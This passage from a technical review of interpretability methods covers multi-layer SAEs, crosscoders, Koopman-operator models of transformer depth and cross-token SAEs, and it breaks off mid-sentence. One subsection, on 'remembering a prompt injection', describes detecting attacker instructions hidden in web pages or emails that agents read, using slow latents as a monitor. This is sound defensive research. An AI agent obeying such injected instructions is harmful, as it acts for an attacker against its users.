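Other methods cover several layers without predicting one from another. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) train a single SAE on the activations of all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. Since the residual stream changes slowly from layer to layer, they expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Most latents were active at several layers over many tokens, but for any one token a latent was often active at only one layer. The variance in the layer at which a latent fires was 1–10% as large for one token as over all tokens.

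Activations at neighbouring layers can point in nearly the same direction and still have different active latents, perhaps because the dictionary contains several similar latents that suit different depths. Lawson and colleagues also used previously trained maps to translate every layer's activations into the final layer's coordinates, and the result was much the same. In larger models, activations at neighbouring layers were more similar and latents stayed active over more layers.

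A crosscoder instead computes one code from all the layers together and decodes it separately for each:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l}\,x_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{\,l}$$

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies them to snapshots of a model from different stages of training. A crosscoder latent can represent a feature that spans several layers, which avoids the duplicates in separate dictionaries. But the encoder takes the later layers as input, so the crosscoder reconstructs them rather than predicting them. The code is also the same at every depth, so it can't show at which layer a feature appears or changes. Lawson and colleagues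 rejected a similar design with one shared code for this reason. Cross-layer transcoders avoid these problems because each latent reads only a single layer.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also trains one dictionary on several layers, but for each token it uses only the layer whose activation has the largest estimated effect on the next-token prediction. With 64 active latents, inserting the reconstructions even lowered the model's next-token loss by 0.20. However, the choice of layer depends on the token that actually comes next, so some of the improvement may come from information about that token.

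### Earlier codes and later errors

If information carries over between layers, an earlier SAE might have captured something that a later one missed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They used linear regressions to predict the SAE's error at that layer from the outputs of earlier SAEs on the previous residual stream, an attention block and an MLP.

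Each of these outputs explained between 6% and 10% of the error. Engels and colleagues also examined the nonlinear error separately, which is what remains after subtracting the part that a linear map can predict from the activation. Earlier outputs explained 4–14% of it. The output of the layer 20 SAE explained 50%, but they caution that this number may be misleading, because the error is defined as the activation minus that same output.

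Earlier codes therefore contain some information that the later SAE loses, and adding it to a circuit analysis could slightly shrink the error terms. Residualized SAEs use this information automatically, since their reconstruction at each layer includes a linear prediction from the previous layer. Between neighbouring layers of Gemma, though, each of these earlier outputs on its own explains at most 10% of the later SAE's error.

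## Modelling depth as a dynamical system

The methods of the last section learn a separate prediction for each pair of layers. Another approach treats the layer number $l$ as time and looks for one rule, $x_{l+1} = F(x_l)$, that describes how the activation $x_l$ at one token changes from layer to layer. A state together with such a rule is a dynamical system. If the rule were linear, $x_{l+1} = A x_l$, the eigenvalues of $A$ would describe how the activation's component along each eigenvector changes. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.5 would halve at every layer, one with an eigenvalue of 1 would stay the same, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.2 would grow by 20%.

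Transformer layers aren't linear, but the Koopman operator gives a linear description of nonlinear systems. The two transformer studies below mostly use it to analyse activations, though one also trains some SAEs with a loss based on it.

### The Koopman operator

Instead of the state itself, the Koopman operator advances functions of the state. For a function $\psi$, it returns the function that gives $\psi$'s value one step later:

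$$(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x) = \psi(F(x))$$

This is linear in $\psi$ even when $F$ is nonlinear, because advancing the sum of two functions is the same as advancing each and then adding them.

Take a state with two numbers that follow the rule

$$x \to 0.5x, \qquad y \to 0.8y + x^2$$

The term $x^2$ makes the rule nonlinear. But because $x$ halves at every step, $x^2$ falls to a quarter, which is a linear rule too. The three functions $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ therefore evolve linearly together:

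$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the state $(2, 1)$, the three values are 2, 1 and 4. One multiplication gives 1, 4.8 and 1, so the next state is $(1, 4.8)$.

The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The eigenvalue 0.8 belongs to the combination $y + x^2/0.55$, which falls from about 8.27 to 6.62. It doesn't describe $y$ alone, which rises from 1 to 4.8 in the same step.

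The example works because the list of functions is closed, meaning that advancing any function on it gives a combination of functions already on the list. With the rule $y \to 0.8y + y^2$, we would have to add $y^2$, whose next value contains $y^3$ and $y^4$, and so on without end. For most systems, a finite list can only be approximately closed.

### The Koopman autoencoder loss

A Koopman autoencoder learns the functions from data. An encoder $E$ turns the state into a code, a matrix $K$ advances the code by one step, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into a state. Given a sequence of states $x_0, \dots, x_T$, Nagdi, Nikolados and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Koopman Operator Using Attention Free Transformers*, use three terms that are common in such models:

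$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|x_t - D(E(x_t))\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lin}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|E(x_i) - K^i E(x_0)\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\|x_i - D(K^i E(x_0))\|_2^2$$

The training loss is a weighted sum of the three. Each rules out a different failure:

- Without the reconstruction term, the code can drop parts of the state that are hard to predict. With the linear term alone, a code of all zeros would be perfect.
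- Without the linear term, $K$ could produce codes that decode correctly but differ from the ones the encoder gives for the same states. The code would then have no fixed meaning over time.
- Without the prediction term, the autoencoder could make all its codes a hundred times smaller and let the decoder scale them back up. The linear term would fall by a factor of 10,000 without any improvement in the predictions. The prediction term measures errors in the original state, and over several steps, so it also catches small errors that build up.

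Nagdi and colleagues add a mild penalty that pulls $K$ towards an orthogonal matrix, because small deviations compound over long sequences. For example, an eigenvalue of 1.1 multiplies the component along its eigenvector by about 117 after 50 steps. The penalty favours stability, but the theory does not require it. In the example above, the penalty would pull $K$ away from the correct matrix.

### What sparsity adds

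These losses don't require the code to be sparse. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) adds an L1 penalty on the code, for physical systems that can settle into one of several states, such as a ball in a landscape with several valleys. The starting points that lead to the same final state form that state's basin. In general, no single continuous code of finite size makes such a system linear everywhere. One difficulty is that a linear map can't have exactly two fixed points, because if two codes are fixed points, so is every point on the line between them.

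A sparse code can get around this with a single matrix. Writing $K_i$ for column $i$ of $K$, the next code is

$$Kz = \sum_i z_i K_i$$

so only the columns of active latents contribute. If the states in one valley activate latents 1 to 3 and those in another activate latents 4 to 6, each valley has its own linear rule within the same matrix. The set of active latents then identifies the valley, and their values describe the position within it.

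The main experiments used 15 artificial two-dimensional systems, with 15 random seeds for each model. Training did not use basin labels, although one variant divided $K$ into as many blocks as the system had basins. The sparse models forecast better over long ranges than models with dense codes when both periodically decoded and re-encoded their predictions. The sparse models' sets of active latents matched the basins well, except near the borders, and accurate forecasts depended on having the right set.

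The dense model had the same set of active latents almost everywhere. This is a weak comparison, because the dense model's activation function and loss gave it no reason to produce zeros, and the test counted any latent above 0.001 in size as active. The forecasting results are better evidence for sparsity. It is unclear how far they carry over to transformers, because a transformer has a few dozen layers rather than thousands of time steps, and its activations don't need to settle anywhere.

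### Attention as an outside input

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, account for the influence of other tokens by treating what the attention block writes to the stream, $u_l$, as an outside input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l + u_l)$$

(The formula leaves out normalisation.) They then choose a list of $N$ functions, $\Psi(x)$, and assume that it evolves linearly:

$$\Psi(x_{l+1}) \approx A\,\Psi(x_l) + B\,u_l$$

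Their estimator, extended dynamic mode decomposition with control, is ordinary least squares. It uses activations, attention writes and next activations from many tokens to find the $A$ and $B$ with the smallest squared error. In the main analysis, the functions are the leading principal components of the activations and random Fourier features, which are waves along random directions. These functions are fixed before the fit, so no sparse code is trained.

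They study the eigenvalues of $A$ because these stay the same when the functions are replaced with linearly independent combinations of them. Replacing $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ in the earlier example with three such combinations changes the matrix, but its eigenvalues remain 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The eigenvalues depend on both the model and the set of functions that the combinations can produce. For example, the list $x, x^2$ is also closed, but its matrix has only the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25.

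### The identifiability theorem

The main theorem concerns how accurately $M$ samples determine the eigenvalues. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and once $M$ is large enough,

$$\max_k \big|\hat\lambda_k - \lambda_{\pi(k)}\big| \le C\sqrt{\frac{N + \log(1/\delta)}{M}}$$

Here $\hat\lambda_k$ are the estimated eigenvalues, $\lambda_k$ the true ones, and $\pi$ the matching between them. Quadrupling the data halves the bound. Dhor and Chen also prove that no other estimator can improve faster with $M$.

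The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The list of functions is exactly closed under the layer's step.
- The attention writes vary in every direction, since otherwise the data could not determine $B$.
- The eigenvalues of $A$ are clearly separated. A second version of the theorem drops this assumption for eigenvalues, though not for eigenvectors.

One important technical condition is that the functions of the state must be uncorrelated with the attention writes, but the model computes those writes from the same residual stream. Dhor and Chen found that some direction of the writes has a correlation of 0.82 to 0.96 with the state, although the state explains only 8–22% of the writes' total variance. When they removed the predictable part of the writes before the fit, the eigenvalues moved 5 to 9 times as much as they differed between two halves of the data. The two ways of handling attention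 therefore give different answers, and Dhor and Chen call this the sharpest open modelling question in their framework.

Closure also holds only approximately. On the middle layer of GPT-2 small, the linear prediction had a relative error of 0.30. The paper doesn't compare this with the error from copying the earlier layer's values, which was a strong baseline in the last section. When closure fails, the estimates also contain a bias that more data can't remove.

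### Reliable eigenvalues, unhelpful directions

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real model, so Dhor and Chen fitted $A$ on two separate halves of the data and compared the results. The theorem predicts that the difference falls as $M^{-0.5}$. They found exponents of $-0.29$ for GPT-2 small, $-0.33$ for Gemma-2-2B and $-0.51$ for Qwen3-8B-Base. Even for Qwen, only the largest difference fell at the predicted rate, while the median fell as $M^{-0.34}$. The theorem may not apply at these sample sizes, since they roughly estimate that GPT-2 needs about 10 million samples and they had 400,000. Comparing the two halves also can't detect a bias that affects both.

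The eigenvectors, or modes, were less useful for explaining behaviour. The test was indirect object identification, where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At layer 9, removing the 8 most relevant modes reduced the model's preference for the right name by 25%. Removing 8 principal components reduced it by 60%, while removing random directions never reduced it by more than 7%. The choice of modes was also unstable, as two different samples of data led to sets of 16 modes with a median agreement of only 0.29.

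Dhor and Chen explain part of this with another theorem. Principal components are always perpendicular, but the eigenvectors of a matrix often aren't. In the three-function example, the eigenvectors for 0.8 and 0.25 are $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -1.82, 1)$, whose lines meet at about 29 degrees, so no set of principal components can include both. The matrices fitted to transformers are far from having perpendicular eigenvectors, so their modes must also differ from the principal components.

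The theorem doesn't predict which set works better. In a separate test, principal components were much better than the modes at predicting the activation one layer later. Most of this advantage had disappeared nine layers later, but the modes never did better.

### A sparse autoencoder with a closure penalty

One part of the paper does train SAEs. Reconstruction and sparsity don't require the latents to form a closed list of functions, so Dhor and Chen add a third term to the loss:

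$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_l - \hat{x}_l\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x_l)\|_1 + \gamma\,\big\|z(x_{l+1}) - A\,z(x_l) - B\,u_l\big\|_2^2$$

The same encoder computes both codes, and $A$ and $B$ are trained along with the SAE. The formula has terms for reconstruction and one step of linear evolution but lacks the decoded prediction term of the usual Koopman autoencoder loss, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted code decodes to the right activation at the next layer.

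They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with three seeds per setting. The table shows the results for TopK SAEs with 32 active latents.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty with $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error in predicting the next code | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Difference between eigenvalues from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Unexplained variance of the activation | 0.222 | 0.255 |
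| Share of latents that are alive | 77% | 58% |
| Similarity between dictionaries from different seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The penalty makes the codes more predictable and the eigenvalues more reproducible, but it somewhat worsens reconstruction and reduces the number of live latents. Part of the gain may come from that reduction, since fewer live latents leave less to predict. At $\gamma = 10$ the dictionary collapsed, with only 4% of its latents alive. Sparse-to-sparse learning avoids this collapse by freezing its encoder.

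Dhor and Chen attribute the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds to the missing closure condition. But the last row shows that enforcing the condition more strongly made the dictionaries less alike, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty will lead to one correct dictionary. The penalty also worked less well with ReLU SAEs, where the eigenvalues became more reproducible but the next code was no easier to predict. Dhor and Chen did not test whether the latents became easier to interpret or preserved more of the model's output.

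They also measured how far existing public SAEs are from being closed, and the answer depended on which latents they picked. The 32 most frequently active latents had about twice the prediction error of the main list of functions, while the 32 with the highest variance had 0.7 times its error. SAEs did worst and their own functions did best in 49% of settings, below the 80% they had planned to require before counting the result as confirmed.

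### One matrix for each topic

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fit linear maps between layers instead of training a sparse code. They take 100 exam questions on each of 57 subjects and, for each subject, fit a single map, shared across all layers, that predicts each layer's activation from the previous layer's. The functions here are the coordinates of the activation, so the fit is ordinary linear regression, restricted to 100 dimensions. The 50 modes that contribute most to the activations form what they call the subject's fingerprint.

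On Qwen2.5-3B, one-layer predictions had an average relative error of 0.184. On the five subjects where the map was compared with copying, the map had an error of 0.190 and copying 0.245, so the map removes roughly 40% of copying's squared error. The best predictor using nonlinear functions of the activation had an error of 0.64. This is much worse than copying, so it probably reflects a poor choice of functions and doesn't show that a linear map is the best one can do.

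The fingerprints identify subjects. For 97% of subjects, the fingerprint from one half of the questions was closest to the same subject's fingerprint from the other half, compared with about 2% by chance. The most similar fingerprint from another subject came from the same broad category, such as science or the humanities, in 72% of cases, compared with 24% by chance. Six other models gave similar results.

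Kayal and Dashti take this as evidence about how the model processes a topic. But activations from different subjects also point in different directions, and they concede that an average activation or a set of principal components might identify the subjects equally well. Their results give some reason to suspect this, because a fingerprint with all 100 modes did about as well as one with 50. With all the modes, the fingerprint is the whole space that the fitted map can produce, so splitting the map into modes no longer matters. They also didn't intervene on the modes, so they haven't tested whether the model uses these directions.

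### Different weights and growing activations

Two facts raise doubts about treating depth as time. A dynamical system usually applies the same rule at every step, but each layer of a transformer has its own weights. Activation norms also grow with depth, so later states come from a different distribution than earlier ones.

Dhor and Chen respond to the first problem by fitting a separate matrix at each layer. They also measured what a single shared matrix would cost:

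| Model | Relative error, one matrix per layer | Relative error, shared matrix | Growth in length per layer | Largest eigenvalue with length included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.263 | 0.433 | 1.111 | 1.137 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.326 | 0.417 | 1.077 | 1.107 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.244 | 0.291 | 1.326 | 1.291 |

The shared matrix is worse for all three models. The eigenvalues of neighbouring layers also differed by 3 to 12 times as much as those from two halves of the data at one layer. These results support separate matrices, but they also confirm the objection, because separate matrices give up much of what makes the dynamical view attractive. With one matrix $A$, its eigenvalues describe any number of steps. With a different matrix at every layer, they describe only one. Consider two layers with the matrices

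$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two layers together multiply one direction by about 4.5, even though both eigenvalues of each layer are 0.5, which would suggest that every direction shrinks. Tracing a mode through several layers therefore requires the actual matrices. The paper's formula for how an intervention spreads through later layers uses powers of a single $A$, and Dhor and Chen acknowledge that they haven't tested the formula on a real model.

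Because activations grow from layer to layer, they defined the eigenvalues relative to each layer's own distribution. They also added the logarithm of the activation's length to the functions. The largest eigenvalue then came close to the measured growth per layer (last two columns of the table). They regard this as a prediction that could have failed.

The match is encouraging, but the explanation is incomplete. If every activation grew by a factor of $g$, the logarithm of its length would increase by the constant $\log g$, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. An eigenvalue of $g$ would come from the ordinary coordinates, which were already among the functions. Comparing the largest eigenvalue with and without the logarithm would show what the logarithm contributes.

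Kayal and Dashti use one map for all layers and don't address the growth in activation length. Their map explains about 99% of the next activation's squared length in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B, but only 73% at the last layer, 35% at the second step, and none at the first. The middle layers could still do different things, because a single map that nearly copies its input could fit them all and miss only the small part where they differ.

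Kayal and Dashti attribute the shared map's poor fit at both ends of the network to strongly nonlinear processing. However, a shared map would also fit badly at a layer whose best linear map differs from those of the other layers. This problem is worse for the early layers because activations grow with depth and least squares gives more weight to long vectors. For the same relative error, an activation four times as long counts 16 times as much. Kayal and Dashti suggest fitting separate maps to blocks of layers in future work. Fitting a separate map to the first step alone would help show whether that step is really nonlinear or just different from the rest.

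## Losses that link neighbouring tokens

The topic, language and tone of a text often stay the same over many tokens, while the current word changes at every step. An activation contains both kinds of information, but standard SAE training does not particularly encourage separate latents for each. Several recent methods encourage this separation by comparing or combining activations from different tokens at the same layer, whereas models of layer dynamics follow one token across layers. The latents learned by these cross-token methods track topics better than those of standard SAEs, but some of their smoothness across tokens comes from the method itself.

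### What a standard SAE assumes about text

For a text of $T$ tokens, the standard SAE loss adds up a separate term $\|x_t - D z_t\|_2^2 + \lambda\,R(z_t)$ for each token, so their order doesn't matter. Here $D$ is the decoder matrix and $R$ the sparsity penalty. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, interpret this loss in Bayesian terms. Minimising it is the same as finding the most probable codes under a prior of the form

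$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

The prior is a product of identical factors, so it treats the codes at different tokens as independent and assigns the same expected sparsity to every position. This is only a starting assumption. If every activation in a French passage encodes that the text is French, a standard SAE can still have a latent that fires on all of them, although the loss does not favour latents that fire consistently across tokens.

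Lubana and colleagues tested the assumption on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily with position in the text, and the correlation between an activation and earlier ones also depended on position. Both stayed nearly constant in artificial data built to have the same statistics at every position. In real text, the activations at 500 earlier tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one.

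The 80% figure comes from choosing the best combination of earlier activations with the current activation already known, so it doesn't mean that one could forecast the next activation this well. For comparison, 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a random vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Since 80% is far above that, treating the activations as independent clearly describes the data poorly.

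The growing number of dimensions is also a problem for an SAE with a fixed limit on active latents. A given set of $k$ latents can describe variation in at most $k$ directions. If the activations vary in more directions than that, an accurate SAE has to use different latents even for activations that lie close together. Lubana and colleagues prove a version of this and suggest that it contributes to feature splitting.

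### A predicted code and a new code

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new. (In the conference version, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) call it a Temporal SAE, which is also the name of a separate method described below.) It works as follows:

1. Encode the current activation and all earlier ones with a ReLU layer.
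2. Use an attention layer to mix the earlier encodings into a predicted code $z_{p,t}$, with the current encoding deciding how much weight each earlier one gets.
3. Subtract the decoded prediction $Dz_{p,t}$ from the activation.
4. Encode what is left with a TopK or BatchTopK rule, written $\sigma$, to get the new code $z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top(x_t - Dz_{p,t})\big)$.

The loss is the reconstruction error of both codes together plus a sparsity penalty on the new code only:

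$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t})\|_2^2 + \lambda\,R(z_{n,t})\Big)$$

Calling this code "predicted" is a slight overstatement, because the current activation helps choose which earlier tokens to use. But the code can only combine what those earlier tokens contain.

The new code is sparse, like that of an ordinary SAE, but the predicted code has no limit on active latents. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained the method with 20 active latents in the new code and found that the two codes together had about 2,660 nonzero entries per token on Pythia-160M and 3,680 on Gemma-2-2B. That is too many to interpret the combined code by listing its active latents.

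The predicted code is simple because it has low rank across tokens. If a story describes three events and the predicted code stays nearly constant during each, the codes for hundreds of tokens are roughly combinations of three vectors, however many latents each vector uses. Lubana and colleagues found that attention patterns and similarity maps had very low rank. Reconstruction stayed about as good when they reduced the dimensions inside the attention layer.

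Since the loss depends on the sum of the two reconstructions, it doesn't fix how much each code should contribute. Early in training the new code contributes most of the reconstruction, and later the predicted code normally does. Sometimes the new code then becomes dominant again and the predicted code ends up useless. This happened often with Llama until Lubana and colleagues switched from TopK to BatchTopK. As a more principled remedy, they suggest training the predicted code to reconstruct the activation by itself and the new code to reconstruct only the remainder.

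The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. For the last two rows, Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a part that changes slowly along the text and a part that changes rapidly. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code resembled the pattern in each part.

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Predicted code | New code | Both codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
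| Explained variance, web text | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Similarity to the slow part | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.19 | – |
| Similarity to the fast part | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 | – |

The predicted part accounts for about 80% of the reconstruction's length on web text but explains only 17% of the variance. A constant vector equal to the average activation would also have a large length but would explain none of the variance. Much of the predicted part may therefore be close to constant, and the new code has to describe most of what distinguishes one activation from another.

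Luo and colleagues didn't reproduce the finding of equal reconstruction quality. The method explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for a BatchTopK SAE. The gap on Pythia was smaller. They trained on half as many tokens as Lubana and colleagues, which may be too few for an attention layer that adds about a billion parameters.

### Events, ambiguous sentences and graphs

Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. Predicted codes were much more similar for tokens within an event than for tokens from different events, while new codes and standard SAE codes had low similarity in general. When they clustered the tokens of a simple children's story, the clusters from predicted codes roughly matched the events, but those from standard SAE codes tended to group all occurrences of a word such as "and".

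Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predicted codes of the subject, verb and object hardly changed between versions, whereas those of the other codes changed a lot. They take this as a sign that the predicted code captures the correct parse. But a code that changes little from word to word would also give stable similarities, whether or not it represents grammar.

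The most convincing experiment uses a graph that the model can't have memorised. Its nodes are ordinary words, and the prompt lists the words visited on a random walk. After enough steps, Gemma predicts words that are neighbours in the graph. A two-dimensional projection of the predicted codes clearly shows the graph's layout, while new codes and standard SAE codes show it only partly. Lubana and colleagues then moved the last token to another node's position in this projection. For four of the nine nodes, the model's predictions shifted to the new node's neighbours, and the same edit failed with all the other codes. The success rate is modest, but unlike the similarity maps, this test checks whether the model uses the information.

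The method works best in the middle of a model. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through, the predicted part no longer dominated. Lubana and colleagues suspect that late layers drop context that isn't needed to predict the next token, and say standard SAEs may suit those layers well.

### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar and word choice change quickly. They reserve 20% of the latents for high-level information and leave 80% for low-level information. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and then all latents together have to reconstruct it:

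$$\mathcal{L} = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ applies only to the high-level code, written $h$ here. A batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the training data. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the first half of the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(h_t^{(i)}, h_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

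The second half is the same with the two tokens swapped. The loss falls when a token's high-level code is more similar to the previous token's code than to codes from other pairs in the batch.

The comparisons with other pairs prevent a trivial solution. If the loss were just the squared difference between neighbouring codes, a constant code would bring it to zero. In a batch with two pairs, if all the codes are identical, every cosine is 1 and each term of the contrastive loss is $-\log\frac{e}{e+e} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the codes match within each pair and are perpendicular between pairs, each term is $-\log\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.31$. A constant code therefore has a higher loss than one that distinguishes the two passages.

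In practice the reconstruction terms also discourage a constant code. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference, the high-level latents didn't collapse, but they were less smooth and less useful for identifying topics. The contrast with other passages seems to help mainly by training the latents to represent what distinguishes one passage from another.

### Topics, grammar and steering

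Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents, 20 of them active per token, on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained classifiers on the SAE codes of exam questions to identify the question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at identifying the subject and the question, and about as well at identifying the part of speech. Classifiers could identify parts of speech from the low-level latents alone, although the loss has no term for grammar.

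The contrastive loss trains the latents to do something close to recognising which question a token came from, so the improvement on that task is unsurprising. Identifying the question's subject is a better test. The choice of comparison token also affects what the latents learn. Using a random earlier token instead of the previous one raised the score for identifying the question by 0.11, lowered the score for parts of speech by 0.10, and hardly changed the score for the subject.

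The loss reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. On Gemma, the Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs both explained 75% of the variance and the BatchTopK SAE 76%, and all three had the same average interpretability score. To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues took each latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens and divided it by the change in the activation, so lower values mean smoother latents. The Temporal SAE's high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the matching group in a Matryoshka SAE. But its low-level latents scored 0.15, compared with 0.12 in the Matryoshka SAE, and the average over all latents barely differed, so the loss mostly moved abrupt changes from the high-level latents to the low-level ones.

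This division may be fragile. Luo and colleagues retrained Temporal SAEs and found the same order on Gemma but the reverse on Pythia, where high-level latents scored 0.18 and low-level latents scored 0.11. Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17, respectively.

The steering tests used 30 latents per SAE, and Llama-3.3-70B judged whether the output contained the intended concept and was still coherent. High-level latents gave a better trade-off between the two than latents from the other SAEs and tolerated a wider range of steering strengths. Strong steering with a standard SAE often made the model repeat a word. Steering normally keeps a latent active over a whole text, which is how high-level latents behave during training. This may explain much of their advantage.

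### Persistent SAEs

Temporal SAEs divide the latents into two groups in advance. Luo and colleagues instead let each latent learn how long it should stay active. The encoder computes a sparse activation $a_j$ for latent $j$ at each token, and this updates a state $h_j$:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\,h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. The only other change to the SAE is one extra number per latent, $\lambda_j$, which has to stay below 0.999.

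Suppose that a latent's state starts at 0, and that its activation is 1 at one token and 0 from then on. After $s$ further tokens the state is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^s$:

| Tokens since the activation | State with $\lambda = 0.9$ | State with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.035 | almost 0 |

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the latent behaves almost like one in a standard SAE. With $\lambda = 0.9$ it hardly responds to a single activation, and the response takes between six and seven tokens to fall by half. If the activation stayed at 1, the state would eventually reach 1 in both cases.

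Training could set every $\lambda$ to nearly zero, so the learned values show whether memory helps reconstruction. On Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda$ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile was 0.44. A latent at the median keeps about 13% of its state after one token, and one at the 95th percentile keeps less than 10% after three. These short timescales were about the same for five ways of initialising $\lambda$ and for training texts of 32 to 512 tokens. Timescales were longer in larger models, with a median $\lambda$ of 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

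The memory reduces reconstruction quality only slightly. Persistent SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK SAEs. However, their decoder uses more latents per token, because about 500 have a nonzero state while only about 22 are newly active. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest values for each token, the Persistent SAE explained slightly less variance than the BatchTopK SAE on both models.

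Fast latents, the half with the lowest $\lambda$, tend to respond to specific strings such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while slow latents, the top 1%, respond to subjects such as cosmology. Automatic descriptions fit the fast latents better. But the states of the slow latents were very good indicators of the current subject in a text spliced together from exam questions. A classifier that used only the slowest latents did nearly as well as one that used latents Luo and colleagues had chosen using the subject labels.

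### Remembering a prompt injection

Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow latents could help monitor AI agents. In a prompt injection, a web page or email that an agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. The researchers collected records of Llama-3.3-70B agents that encountered an injection but didn't follow it, along with harmless records, and ran Gemma-2-2B on them. They trained a classifier on Gemma's activations at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it, without retraining, to activations up to 350 tokens later.

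Fast latents and standard SAEs gave the best signal right after the injection, but their accuracy fell towards chance as the distance grew, while the states of the slow latents kept a clearer signal. In a second test, Luo and colleagues asked Gemma whether the record contained an injection and pushed its activation along a direction built from the latents that the classifier relied on. The direction built from slow latents changed Gemma's answer most at every distance.

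The learned timescales are too short for the states alone to explain this. Among the slow Gemma latents the paper lists as examples, the largest $\lambda$ is 0.918. After 350 tokens, such a latent would keep about $0.918^{350} \approx 10^{-13}$ of its original state. Unless a few latents have $\lambda$ very close to the limit, later activations must have refreshed the signal, and Luo and colleagues give renewed activation as one of two likely sources. In that case, Gemma's own activations still contained information about the injection, and the state mainly averaged it over nearby tokens.

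### Averages over longer passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that these changes are not enough. A Temporal SAE still has to reconstruct every token's activation, so its loss rewards latents for particular words and formatting. They argue, for example, that a latent for backtracking in a chain of reasoning should respond to "let's return and try another" but not to "Please wait by the entrance", even though "wait" often accompanies backtracking.

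They therefore average the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encode the average. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the averages of two neighbouring chunks and $\hat{y}(\mu)$ for the decoded output, two of their losses are

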